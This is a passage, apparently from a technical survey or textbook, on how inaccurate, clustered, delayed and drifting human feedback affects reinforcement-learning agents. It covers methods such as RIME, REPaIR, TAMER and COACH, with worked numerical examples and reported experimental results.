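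The second trainer gets all five labels wrong in one-fifth of the states. Each label multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds in favour of the wrong answer reach 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and Advise gives that answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. To outweigh this, the agent's own experience would have to favour the right answer by more than 1,024 to 1. More advice from this trainer makes the problem worse, since after 25 labels the odds in favour of the wrong answer are about 10¹⁵ to 1.

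A better estimate of the trainer's consistency C wouldn't help, because 0.8 is already the correct value for both trainers. Checking for contradictory feedback would be misleading, because the second trainer never contradicts itself. Extra trainers would help only if they misjudged different states.

An agent that knew about the clustering could limit the damage. Let m be the probability that the trainer misjudges a state, and s the probability that a single label is a slip. For u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones, the probability of the record if the action is good is proportional to

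(1 − m)(1 − s)^u s^v + m s^u (1 − s)^v.

If the action is bad, m and 1 − m swap. However many labels agree, the odds that they are right never exceed (1 − m)/m. With m = 0.15 and s = 0.07, the trainer is still right about 80 per cent of the time, but five agreeing labels are right with a probability of only 85 per cent. The agent's own experience can overrule a probability of 85 per cent much more easily than one near 100 per cent. To estimate m and s separately, an experimenter needs repeated labels in the same states and a reference policy to score them against.

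The harm also depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose a trainer in the five-square game is always wrong on one of the three middle squares, and the agent follows the labels. If that is square 1, the agent loses only the games that start there, but if it is square 3, the agent turns back every time it gets close to the reward and never wins.

### Close comparisons

When people label which of two clips they prefer, they make more mistakes if the clips are similar in quality. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots and found that their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference in total reward shrank. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern. It also let people skip pairs they couldn't judge, and they skipped more often when the difference was small.

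The agent's choice of questions affects the trainer's error rate. Many agents train several reward models and ask about the pairs of clips on which the models disagree most, because those labels should be the most informative. *S-EPOA* proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the models disagree most when the two clips are almost equally good. These are also the pairs that people judge least accurately.

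In the *CLARIFY* experiments, people labelled pairs from a walking task correctly 67 per cent of the time when the agent chose pairs by disagreement, and 87 per cent of the time when it chose pairs that were easier to tell apart. Each figure comes from only three runs of 100 labels, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. Even so, a value of C measured with one way of choosing pairs may be badly wrong for another.

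The simulated trainer in *S-EPOA* reproduces this pattern by guessing whenever the recordings behind the two clips have nearly equal total rewards. At one setting in a running task, it did not have to guess on 24 per cent of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 46 per cent of those chosen by the new selection method. If half the guesses are wrong, its error rate is 38 per cent when pairs are chosen by disagreement and 27 per cent under the new method.

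### How RIME filters suspect labels

Several methods try to find and remove wrong preference labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If a partly trained reward model's prediction differs strongly from a label, the label is probably wrong.

RIME measures the disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the model's prediction. For a label that picks one clip, this is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to that clip being better. RIME then does one of three things:

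- If the divergence is below a lower threshold, RIME keeps the label.
- If it is above an upper threshold of 3 ln 10, RIME reverses the label. This happens when the model gave the chosen clip a probability of less than 1 in 1,000.
- If it is between the two thresholds, RIME leaves the label out of training.

The lower threshold is

−ln ρ + αρ + β · s,

where ρ is the largest loss among the trusted labels at the last update, α is a constant set to 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. The weight β starts at 3 and falls to 1, so RIME accepts more labels early on, when the model's predictions are poor. In a task called Walker, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, the threshold settled at about 0.97. RIME then kept a label if the model gave the chosen clip a probability of at least 38 per cent.

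RIME performed well when labels were flipped at random. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, it scored 741 in Walker. PEBBLE, the method it extends, has no filter and scored 431. A simulated robot arm pressed a button successfully in 80 per cent of attempts with RIME and 22 per cent with PEBBLE.

Collecting more labels helped much less at higher error rates. With 40 per cent errors in Walker, ten times as many labels raised RIME's average score only from 498 to 555. Trainers rarely label the same pair of clips twice, so random errors can cancel out only when the reward model generalises across similar pairs.

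Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. They asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Each student labelled pairs for RIME and PEBBLE in the same session, in shuffled order, without knowing which agent had produced each pair. Almost 40 per cent of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do repeated backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

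This is encouraging evidence that a filter designed for random errors can work with people. The students' mistakes may have been mostly about close pairs, or the experts' reward function may have counted reasonable judgements as errors. The test had no control in which RIME learned the same task from labels flipped at random at the same rate, so it can't show whether the students' errors were easier or harder to handle than random ones.

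### Putting the errors in particular places

Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that depended on the clips. A simulated trainer ranked pairs by their true reward, and the researchers then flipped the same proportion of labels in several different ways:

- Uniform errors are random flips at a fixed rate.
- Similarity errors are more likely when the two clips are alike. One version uses the distance between the recorded states and actions, and gives a flip the probability min(1, 1/distance²). Another first compresses each clip into a short list of numbers with a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE).
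- Magnitude errors fall on pairs that differ greatly in some physical quantity, such as the torque on the robot's joints. Large torques can make a movement look unstable and so mislead a person watching it.
- Margin errors fall on the pairs for which the agent's own reward model predicts the most nearly equal rewards. The affected pairs change as the model learns.
- Hybrid errors combine the margin score with a similarity or magnitude score. A weight α sets the balance between the two.

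The table gives the final score with 40 per cent errors, averaged over five runs. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Quadruped is a four-legged walker.

| Kind of error | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 119.7 | 308.5 | 102.3 |
| Similarity, by distance | 359.9 | 270.3 | 89.3 |
| Similarity, by VAE | 94.4 | 212.0 | 130.2 |
| Magnitude | 271.3 | 114.4 | 107.0 |
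| Margin | 113.4 | 2.2 | 120.2 |
| Distance-hybrid | 170.4 | 0.04 | 90.7 |
| VAE-hybrid | 84.0 | 251.0 | 120.1 |
| Magnitude-hybrid | 90.1 | 79.1 | 58.2 |

In HalfCheetah, the agent reached 308.5 with uniform errors but learned nothing with distance-hybrid errors. The gap is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A weakness in RIME's filter could explain the collapse. When the reward model gives each of two clips a probability of about 0.5 of being preferred, either label has a divergence of about 0.69. This is below the threshold of 0.97 that RIME reached in Walker, so a wrong label on such a pair would pass the filter. Once the model has learned from enough of these wrong labels, correct labels start to diverge strongly from its predictions, and RIME may discard or even reverse them.

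The results for PEBBLE, which has no filter, support this explanation. In HalfCheetah, PEBBLE scored 280 with 40 per cent distance-hybrid errors and 234 with uniform ones, so clustering the errors didn't measurably lower its score. RIME beat PEBBLE when the errors were uniform but did worse than PEBBLE when they were clustered. The two methods also differ in how they prepare the reward model before any labels arrive, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the filter.

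Clustering seems to help the agent in Walker, where it scored 359.9 with similarity errors and 119.7 with uniform ones. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so labelling them wrongly does little damage. The Walker result is less certain than the one in HalfCheetah. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, and the study makes so many comparisons that one or two gaps of that size could arise by chance. There was no such benefit with PEBBLE. The uniform score is also surprisingly low, since Cheng and colleagues reported 498 for RIME with the same error rate and number of labels.

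Three robot-arm tasks provide better evidence that clustered errors can be easier to handle. With 40 per cent magnitude errors, RIME scored 2,907 at pressing a button, compared with 1,238 for uniform errors. It also did much better with magnitude errors at hammering and at sweeping a ball into a hole. This is probably because these errors share an obvious feature, which makes them easier for the filter to recognise.

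Similarity errors did more harm than uniform errors in the button task. At an error rate of 30 per cent, RIME scored 1,306 with similarity errors and 2,782 with uniform errors. One possible reason is that a small difference in the arm's position can decide whether it presses the button, so two clips can look alike but differ greatly in value.

Clustering can therefore help or hurt learning. Errors do little harm when they involve nearly equal clips, but a lot when they involve a distinction the task depends on. The effect also depends on the agent's method, because a filter may remove one pattern of errors and miss another.

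Across the three walking tasks, errors that depended on the clips led to a lower average score than uniform errors in 83 per cent of comparisons at an error rate of 10 per cent. The figure was 46 per cent at an error rate of 20 per cent, 75 per cent at 30 per cent, and 67 per cent at 40 per cent. These percentages count every difference in score, however small, and include an artificial type of error designed to get past RIME.

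Some of the simulated errors are also harsher than a person's are likely to be. The margin trainer mislabels every pair selected for errors, whereas a person who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. To reach an error rate of 40 per cent by guessing, that person would have to guess on 80 per cent of pairs. People also can't see the agent's reward model, so they can't aim their mistakes at its weak points. For magnitude-hybrid errors, the researchers tried several values of α and chose one separately for each task and error rate, which may have exaggerated the harm.

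Li and colleagues found that an agent can do better when its training takes account of the kind of mistakes to expect. In Walker with similarity errors, they trained RIME only on the pairs least likely to be mislabelled. When they knew the error rate and left out that proportion of pairs, the agent consistently did better than with ordinary RIME. Keeping only the half least likely to be mislabelled, which doesn't require knowing the rate, helped when 30 or 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. Using either method with a real person would first require finding out which pairs that person tends to get wrong.

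### Vision-language models as trainers

Li and colleagues also used trainers whose mistakes nobody had programmed. They asked three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that takes images and text, to compare pictures from each of two tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Soccer, a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal. For each model, the researchers trained another agent on labels with random errors at the same rate as the model's. Higher scores are better, so −201 is much better than −2,237.

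| Task | Model size (parameters) | Error rate | Score with model's labels | Score with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time in CartPole, yet its labels were far more useful than labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of its mistakes were on pairs of pictures in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. Suppose 92 per cent of pairs are nearly equal, and a trainer guesses on those but is always right about the rest. The trainer's error rate is 46 per cent, but every label about a large difference is correct. If the same share of labels were flipped at random, 46 per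 cent of the labels about large differences would be wrong too.

The two larger models made far fewer mistakes in CartPole, but their agents did worse than the matched controls. The models' few remaining errors may have concerned more important differences. The gap could also be due to chance, because each of the larger models had only one run.

None of the agents solved Soccer, whether they learned from a model's labels or from randomly flipped ones. In one picture the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. A person might also miss a ball hidden behind the goal frame. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' errors resemble human ones, but they tested no people and left user studies to future work.

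### Finding the errors with outside information

Labels alone don't generally reveal where a trainer goes wrong. If a trainer always prefers the faster of two clips, the labels look the same whether speed is the goal or the trainer has misunderstood the task. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about feedback on language models' answers, where the error rate varies from one answer to the next. Its method therefore uses a small set of reliable labels to estimate two error rates for each answer, one for marking a good answer as bad and one for the reverse. The paper suggests getting the reliable labels from experts or by having people label the same item repeatedly.

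Another approach is to assume which features make mistakes likely. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of an error in each comparison of two written answers. The estimate is based on the answers' length, how predictable their text is to the language model, and how far apart the model rates them. This method needs no reliable labels, but it can find only mistakes that are related to the chosen features.

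An agent in interactive reinforcement learning often also receives the task's own reward, and an earlier method called REPaIR uses that reward to check evaluative advice. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, starts from the observation that mistakes often depend on the state and action. For example, a person who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend may give good advice in general but bad advice near the arm's limits.

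For each labelled action in each state, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any episode that included it. It places this total on a scale from 0 to 1:

trust in praise = (best total for this action − lowest best total) / (highest best total − lowest best total).

Trust in criticism is 1 minus this number. REPaIR keeps the label if trust is high enough, reverses it if trust is very low, and discards it otherwise.

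Suppose the best totals range from −110 to 90, and one action has appeared in an episode that scored 80. Praise for that action gets a trust of 190/200 = 0.95, and criticism gets 0.05. With the thresholds used for Policy Shaping, 0.05 and 0.35, REPaIR keeps the praise and turns the criticism into praise.

REPaIR can tell disastrous actions from harmless ones, but it is less able to tell a harmless action from the best one. On the five squares, the agent may go up from square 2, turn round and still reach the reward. The episode then has the highest possible total of 1, so REPaIR would reverse a trainer's correct criticism of the upward move. A small penalty for each move, which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used, would lower the total only slightly. REPaIR also needs some successful episodes before it can recognise good advice, but an agent needs advice most before its first success.

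In simulation, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The simulated trainer was always right in some states and always wrong in the rest, like the second trainer in the example at the start of this section. The researchers compared Policy Shaping combined with REPaIR, at one fixed setting of the agent's estimate Ĉ, to ordinary Policy Shaping at ten settings.

REPaIR's clearest success came when the trainer was right in 40 per cent of the states. It did significantly better than all ten settings of Ĉ, as expected, since no single value can make the agent trust the trainer in some states and not in others. When the trainer was right in 80 per cent of the states, REPaIR did better than five settings, about as well as three and worse than two. Five of the ten settings were below 0.5 and so reversed every label, which makes them easy to beat when most labels are right.

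The REPaIR filter could also worsen performance when the trainer was perfect. The researchers added it to two versions of another method, TAMER+RL, which combines a prediction of the trainer's feedback with the task's reward. One version did significantly worse than 50 per cent of the settings without REPaIR, and the other did significantly worse than 60 per cent.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues then tried REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup on a table. The trainer was a camera system that gave praise when the gripper moved closer to the cup and criticism otherwise. In the first tests, the arm completely hid the cup from the camera in 25 per cent of positions and partly hid it in another 12.5 per cent. In those positions, the system often criticised good moves. These real errors clustered by position, but also varied with changes in the lighting and the arm's movements.

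REPaIR had the highest average score, 1,788, compared with 1,680 for Policy Shaping at Ĉ = 0.8 and 1,027 at Ĉ = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The test shows that a physical robot can learn from feedback filtered this way, but it does not show that the filter improves learning.

The camera's errors are also only indirect evidence about human trainers. A person whose view is blocked could make the same mistakes, but the camera's errors tend to be undue criticism, whereas people tend to praise too much. The camera can respond to every move immediately, whereas a person who responds slowly may label the wrong action, producing a different kind of cluster. A person can also lean to one side to see the cup when the arm hides it.

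## Labels that arrive late

A trainer can judge every action correctly and still mislead the agent by pressing the button too late. Suppose the agent on the five squares goes up from square 2 and then down from square 1. The trainer presses "wrong" for the upward move, but the agent is already moving down. The agent therefore applies the label to the downward move, which was correct.

### What lateness does to accuracy

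As an illustration, suppose every state offers one good action and one bad one. The trainer judges 95 per cent of actions correctly, but half the labels arrive one action late. Labels that arrive on time are correct 95 per cent of the time. If the next action is equally likely to be good or bad, late labels are correct only half the time. The measured accuracy is therefore

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725.

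Lateness does much less harm if the trainer recommends actions instead. Suppose the best action stays the same from one step to the next 95 per cent of the time. A late recommendation is correct if the trainer was right and the best action hasn't changed, or if the trainer was wrong and the best action has changed. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the measured accuracy is

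0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.905 = 0.9275,

or about 92.8 per cent. An experimenter who compared the two figures might conclude that people are much better at recommending actions than at judging them, although this trainer is equally good at both.

Both results follow from one formula. Let C be the accuracy of the trainer's judgement, ℓ the share of labels that arrive one action late, and k the probability that the correct label stays the same from one action to the next. Then

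measured accuracy = ½ + (C − ½) × [1 − 2ℓ(1 − k)].

The value of k depends partly on the agent. If the agent shuttles between squares 2 and 3, its moves are alternately right and wrong, so k is 0. If every label is also late, the measured accuracy is 5 per cent. An agent that estimated the trainer's reliability would start to reverse the labels, which would work while it kept shuttling. Once it made only good moves, k would be 1, the measured accuracy would return to 95 per cent, and nearly all the reversed labels would be wrong.

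### Where advice went wrong in Mountain Car

Lateness may help explain why people's recommendations in the Mountain Car trial were far more accurate than their right-or-wrong labels. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, so the best action usually stays the same for many steps, and a late recommendation can still be right. Bignold and colleagues mapped the accuracy of both kinds of advice by the car's position and velocity, each divided into 20 bins. Recommendations were wrong mostly in the middle of the map, where the best action changes. The accuracy of right-or-wrong labels varied widely across the map, with no obvious pattern.

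Bignold and colleagues hypothesize that latency explains this. A response that missed the half-second window could count towards the next step. A late recommendation to accelerate left would usually still be right, but a late verdict on an action would often be wrong, because an untrained agent is unlikely to take the same action twice in a row.

The maps fit this hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. The places where the best action changes may also be the hardest to judge. The lack of pattern in the right-or-wrong labels may only reflect how few there were. The 20 participants gave advice on an average of about nine steps each, and those who recommended actions did so on more than twice as many steps as those who gave right-or-wrong labels. That leaves about 60 right-or-wrong labels at most for a map with 400 bins.

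Labels would also have to be late very often for lateness alone to explain the measured accuracy of 48 per cent. Suppose people judged 95 per cent of actions correctly and the agent chose at random among its three actions, one of which was best. Even if every label came one step late, the measured accuracy would be 55 per cent. If the agent never took the same action twice in a row, accuracy could fall to 48 per cent, but only if more than three-quarters of the labels were late. People probably misjudged some actions too. Bignold and colleagues suggest that judging each action in each state is harder than recommending actions by a simple rule. They could have tested whether labels were late by scoring each one against the previous action, but they did not.

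### How TAMER spreads a label over recent actions

An agent can allow for late labels without giving them less weight overall. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A TAMER agent learns to predict the label the trainer would give each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted label. It ignores the task's own reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects, so the agent only has to work out which recent action a label refers to.

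TAMER does this in four steps:

1. Assume that each label refers to a single recent action.
2. Choose a probability distribution for the delay between an action and its label. Knox and Stone rule out delays of less than 0.2 seconds, because people can't respond that fast.
3. Give each recent action a credit equal to the probability that the label refers to it. This is the area under the distribution for the period when the action was on screen, measured back from the button press.
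4. Use the label to update the predictions for these actions, in proportion to their credit.

In Knox and Stone's version of Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose a trainer presses the button 0.1 seconds after the latest action begins. Each 0.1 seconds of overlap with the assumed range is worth a credit of 0.25, which gives:

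| Action | Time on screen, in seconds before the press | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.10 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Two earlier | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.375 |
| Four earlier | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.125 |

The latest action gets no credit, although a simpler agent would have given it the whole label.

To update its predictions, the agent adds up its current predictions for the four credited actions, weighted by credit, and compares the total with the actual label. Suppose the agent keeps a table with one prediction for each action in each state, all the predictions are 0, the label is +1 and the step size is 0.2. The predictions for the two middle actions rise by 0.075 each and the other two by 0.025 each. (Knox and Stone used a linear model instead of a table, so each label also affected predictions for similar states.)

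Some of the praise therefore goes to actions that didn't earn it. This matters little if the actions around the good one vary, because only the good one gets credit consistently. But if the same bad action always comes just before the good one, the agent can't tell which of them the trainer liked.

Knox and Stone illustrate the method with a different distribution, a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. It rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, which allows for an occasional very slow response. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used a gamma distribution in the same way to match spoken feedback to an agent's actions.

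Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents with TAMER. Over 20 attempts, these agents reached the goal in less total time, on average, than agents that learned from the task's reward alone. The study didn't include a version of TAMER without credit assignment, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from spreading the labels.

Slower actions can make credit assignment unnecessary. In Knox and Stone's other task, Tetris, the agent acted less than once per second, and they gave each label to the latest action. They found that people can label individual actions when these are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. Cederborg and colleagues also avoided the problem, by making Pac-Man stand still after each move. A car or a helicopter can't stop after every action, and slowing down a simulation may change the task.

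### Choosing the range of delays

Researchers have assumed very different delays. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) used a range of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds for a grid world where each move took about 0.8 seconds. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used 0.2 to 4 seconds for the video game Bowling. In Mountain Car, where each action lasts 0.15 seconds, the *Deep TAMER* range would spread each label over about 25 actions.

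A wide range is more likely to include the right action, but it also gives credit to more of the wrong ones. Deep TAMER still worked well in Bowling, where its agents often scored higher than the people who trained them after 15 minutes of human feedback.

A robot can add its own delay. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal trained a wheeled humanoid robot called Nexi and assumed that labels came 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an action. But Nexi took time to change speed or direction, so the program started a new action before anyone could see it. The program could then assign a label meant for the old movement to the new action. To prevent this, the researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and all other actions 1.5 seconds.

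There is little evidence on how much the exact range matters. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compared credit windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on the PathBB task. The agent succeeded in 69, 71 and 76 per cent of attempts, but the results varied so much that these differences could easily be due to chance.

An experimenter can measure delays instead of using a range from another study. During practice, the agent can make mistakes at known moments while the program records how long each person takes to press "wrong". The practice should include both obvious and subtle mistakes, because people probably respond faster to obvious ones.

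### Labels for actions that haven't happened yet

People also give labels too early. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, noticed in informal tests that people sometimes responded to what they thought the agent was about to do, much as Sophie's players used rewards as hints. They compare this to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street, to stop the child before anything harmful happens.

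TAMER assigns such labels to the wrong actions because it considers only past ones. Suppose the agent on the five squares has just gone down from square 1 to square 2, and something on the screen shows that it will go up next. The trainer presses "wrong" to stop the upward move, but TAMER applies the criticism to the downward move or to earlier moves.

Knox and colleagues redesigned TAMER to separate the two kinds of feedback. While Nexi carried out one action, it announced the next, for example by saying "left". The trainer used one pair of buttons to judge the current action and another to judge the announced one. The program assigned credit separately for each pair, then used both sets of labels to train the same model. Feedback on the announced action lets a trainer stop a mistake before it happens, which is useful because a robot may need a long time to undo a bad move.

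The 2012 paper describes a prototype and leaves experiments comparing it with ordinary TAMER to future work. The design also depends on people choosing the right pair of buttons under time pressure. Without the second pair, the agent would have to infer from timing alone whether a label was a late judgement or an early warning.

### From simulated delays to late interventions

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested delayed labels with a simulated trainer. An agent had to find the goal in a maze, and the trainer labelled each step by whether it brought the agent closer. Each label arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. If each step was equally likely to be good or bad and the agent treated every label as immediate, only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of the labels would be correct for the steps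 it applied them to, even though the trainer labelled every step correctly.

Adding the trainer's labels to the task's reward helped the agent learn when the labels were immediate, but when they were delayed, the agent did no better than one without a trainer. The delay was the only difference between the two tests, so it must have eliminated the benefit.

The DQN-TAMER agent did better. It treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely, which was wrong but close enough to be useful. It also learned separate predictions for the trainer's labels and the task's reward, and relied less on the labels as training went on. Because the method combines these changes, its success can't be attributed entirely to better matching of labels to actions.

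Recent work has extended the problem to trainers who take control instead of pressing a button. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before it would crash, the robot learns to avoid hitting a tree but may not learn to stay on the path.

Human experts in the experiments intervened late without being told to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. A distribution of reaction times can't describe the second kind of delay, because it depends on the expert's patience and on how quickly the mistake gets worse.

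Zhu and colleagues therefore model the expert's tolerance. They assume that an expert intervenes when the total error over a recent stretch of behaviour exceeds a threshold. The expert gives a rough report of this threshold afterwards. If one stretch made an expert intervene and another did not make an equally or less tolerant expert intervene, the first must contain worse errors in total. A model trained on many such comparisons learns how bad each action was, including actions long before the intervention, and the agent learns to avoid the worst ones. In simulated driving and humanoid control tasks, this method led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

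Delay is also a problem when a method converts live ratings into preference labels. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings from 50 people to compare short clips of behaviour. It compared clips within the same five seconds because people's standards change during a session. Each five-second window holds ten clips, so a half-second delay would match each rating to the clip after the one it was about. This problem doesn't arise when people compare recorded clips before answering.

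### Telling a late trainer from an unreliable one

An experimenter can detect late labels from a log of raw button times. The experimenter scores each label against the action on screen when the trainer pressed the button, then against the action on screen 0.2 seconds earlier, and so on. If accuracy rises as the labels shift back in time, the trainer was late.

Suppose the trainer from the first illustration watches an agent whose actions last one second each. The trainer responds between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds after an action begins, with every delay in that range equally likely, so half the labels are late. Shifting the labels back gives these results:

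| Shift back in time | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.5% |
| 0.2 seconds | 83.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 95% |
| 0.8 seconds | 83.8% |
| 1 second | 72.5% |
| 1.5 seconds | 50% |

If a simulated trainer flips labels at a fixed rate, leaving 72.5 per cent of them accurate, shifting the labels in time would not raise the accuracy, because the flipped labels are wrong about the actions they refer to.

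Discounting the late trainer's labels would waste most of what the trainer knows. By the measure used earlier for Advise, a label provides an average of 0.44 units of evidence at 72.5 per cent accuracy and 2.65 at 95 per cent. An agent that set Ĉ to 0.725 would need about six labels to learn as much as it could from one correctly matched label. The experimenter should therefore correct the timing before estimating C.

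The table also shows why the log needs exact times. If it recorded only which action was on screen at each press, the experimenter could shift the labels only by whole actions. A shift of one action would correct the late labels but misplace the ones that were on time, so accuracy would stay at 72.5 per cent and the experimenter would not notice the lateness.

With only a few dozen labels, one shift may look best by chance. The experimenter can guard against this by choosing the shift from half the log and measuring accuracy on the other half. The test also needs an agent that makes both good and bad moves, because shifting the labels makes no difference when every move is good. Shifts in the other direction are also worth trying, because if accuracy rises when labels move forward in time, the trainer may have been responding to what the agent was about to do.

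## Trainers who change during a session

A single value of C describes a trainer only if the trainer behaves the same way throughout the session, even when the agent matches every label to the right action. People make more mistakes as they tire and fewer as they get to know the task. Some raise their standards as the agent improves, and many stop giving labels once it seems to have learned.

An average can hide a change in a trainer's accuracy. Suppose a trainer is right 95 per cent of the time in the first half of a session and 55 per cent in the second, an average of 75 per cent. One action gets one "right" label early and two "wrong" labels late. For an agent that uses Advise with Ĉ = 0.75, the action's net label count is −1, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25 per cent chance, that the action is good.

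With the true rates, the early label outweighs the two late ones. The "right" multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, while each "wrong" divides them by only 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. The odds become 19 / 1.22² = 12.7 to 1, so the action has a 93 per cent chance of being good. The agent reached the opposite conclusion even though it used the trainer's exact average accuracy.

### Tiredness and practice

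Records of people labelling pictures are useful for studying how individuals change during a session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, analysed CIFAR-10H, a data set for which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The workers were right 94.9 per cent of the time on average, but 18 of them lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session. Nine of the 18 passed the data set's attention checks, so an experimenter relying on those checks would have kept them.

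Fewer than one worker in a hundred had a decline this large. If every worker had been 95 per cent accurate throughout, chance alone would have produced one or two such declines. Less accurate workers' scores vary more, so chance may account for a few others. Harder pictures don't explain the declines, because other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures.

The task was also short and easy, and people may change more during demanding work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. In the early morning, the radiologists judged 82.7 per cent of healthy cases to be healthy, compared with 71.7 per cent in the late morning.

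Accuracy doesn't always decline steadily. One of the picture labellers was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another's accuracy briefly fell to about 15 per cent midway through the session and then recovered. A third improved at the start, stayed close to perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

There is less evidence about how practice affects people who train agents. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, expected trainers to understand the task better and predict the agent's behaviour more accurately as they go on, but did not measure this. If the researchers are right, an agent that estimates C in the first few minutes and never updates it will undervalue later labels.

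### Labels that compare the agent with its past behaviour

A trainer may also start labeling the same action differently without becoming a better or worse judge. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues demonstrated this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online workers had to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step they set a slider between −50 and 50. The negative end included scolding and a mild electric shock, and the positive end included praise and treats.

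Each person watched three walks, which the researchers had programmed in advance. On the third walk, every dog avoided the green squares but took a longer route than necessary. The groups differed only in what they had seen on the first two walks. The table gives their labels for the first step of the third walk:

| First two walks | Change in the dog's behaviour | Mean label | Median label |
|---|---|---|---|
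| Straight across the green squares | Improved | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour | Stayed the same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest safe route | Got worse | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people who had watched a bad dog praised the same step that the other two groups criticized. The first group's labels differed significantly from those of each of the other groups (p < 0.01). A fixed-rate trainer can't reproduce this result because its labels depend only on the current state and action.

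The researchers had also told people whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, so some of the effect may come from that description and not from watching the dog. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such labels with the advantage function:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here π is the agent's current policy. Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent usually does in that state.

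The paper's argument is easiest to follow with three actions. As an illustration, suppose they are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent almost always takes one of them, the advantages are:

| The agent's usual action | Label for the middling action | Label for the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Middling | 0 | +0.4 |
| Best | −0.4 | 0 |

The trainer praises the middling action while it is an improvement and criticises it once the agent can do better. The trainer also gradually stops praising the best action as the agent adopts it. Both techniques are standard in behaviour training. The first resembles rewarding a rat for approaching a chain, and later only for pulling it.

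The dog experiment fits this formula only in part. A dog that repeats its usual step should get a label of about 0, and a dog that has got worse should get the lowest label. But the unchanged dog got the lowest average, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. People may have compared the dog both with its past behaviour and with the behaviour they wanted.

### How COACH uses these labels

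Actor-critic methods divide learning between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues derived from their model, a person's labels replace the critic. The agent's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. After a label f, the agent changes them by

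Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

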